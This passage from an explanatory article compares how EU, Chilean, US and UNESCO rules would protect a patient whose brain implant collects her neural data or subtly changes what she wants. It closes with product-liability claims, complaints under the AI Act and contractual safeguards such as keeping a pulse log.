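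The paper's recommendations include clearer responsibilities for handling data, common standards and more international cooperation. It would match the rules to each use and its risks. The European Group on Ethics wants governments to look beyond individual devices to the infrastructure they share. Neither approach would give the woman a claim of her own. The UN Human Rights Council has at least acknowledged her problem, noting in resolution 58/6 that some applications might modify or manipulate thoughts.

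### Which rules would help the woman

| Law | Collection of her data | Influence on what she wants | What she can do herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Strong protection | Limits only the data that someone could use to influence her | Demand a copy or deletion, and sue |
| AI Act (EU) | Mostly left to the GDPR | Bans manipulation that causes significant harm, with room for lawful treatment | Complain to a national authority |
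| Chile's constitution | Protected, as Emotiv learned | Possibly protected, but untested | Go to court within 30 days |
| US state neural-data laws | Protected, with gaps in the definitions | Not covered | Ask for access or deletion in many cases, and complain to the state |
| US medical-device law | Security requirements | Covered only as part of safety and effectiveness | Report a problem, though many lawsuits are barred |
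| UNESCO's Recommendation | Calls for special protection | Opposes manipulation | Nothing directly |

If the manufacturer sold a patient's mood record to an insurer, she would have a strong claim in Europe and might get help from officials in some US states. But she might have no claim anywhere if the implant's pulses had slowly dulled her ambition, because the company could have collected every signal lawfully, obtained her consent to surgery and improved her depression score.

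Europe's new product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, come closest to helping. They treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for medically recognised damage to their psychological health. Anxiety caused by a faulty update could qualify. If the system made someone content with a more limited life, that almost certainly would not qualify, because no doctor would diagnose it as an injury.

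Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so her husband or her clinic could do so even if she doesn't notice the change. They would still need the pulse log and the results of the on-off test to support the complaint.

A contract could fill part of the legal gap before legislators act. Before surgery, the clinic could require the manufacturer to respect the patient's list of unwelcome changes, keep the log and pay for independent tests. The contract should also let the trustee who holds the log enforce those promises, because the patient may no longer want to complain by the time the manufacturer breaks them.
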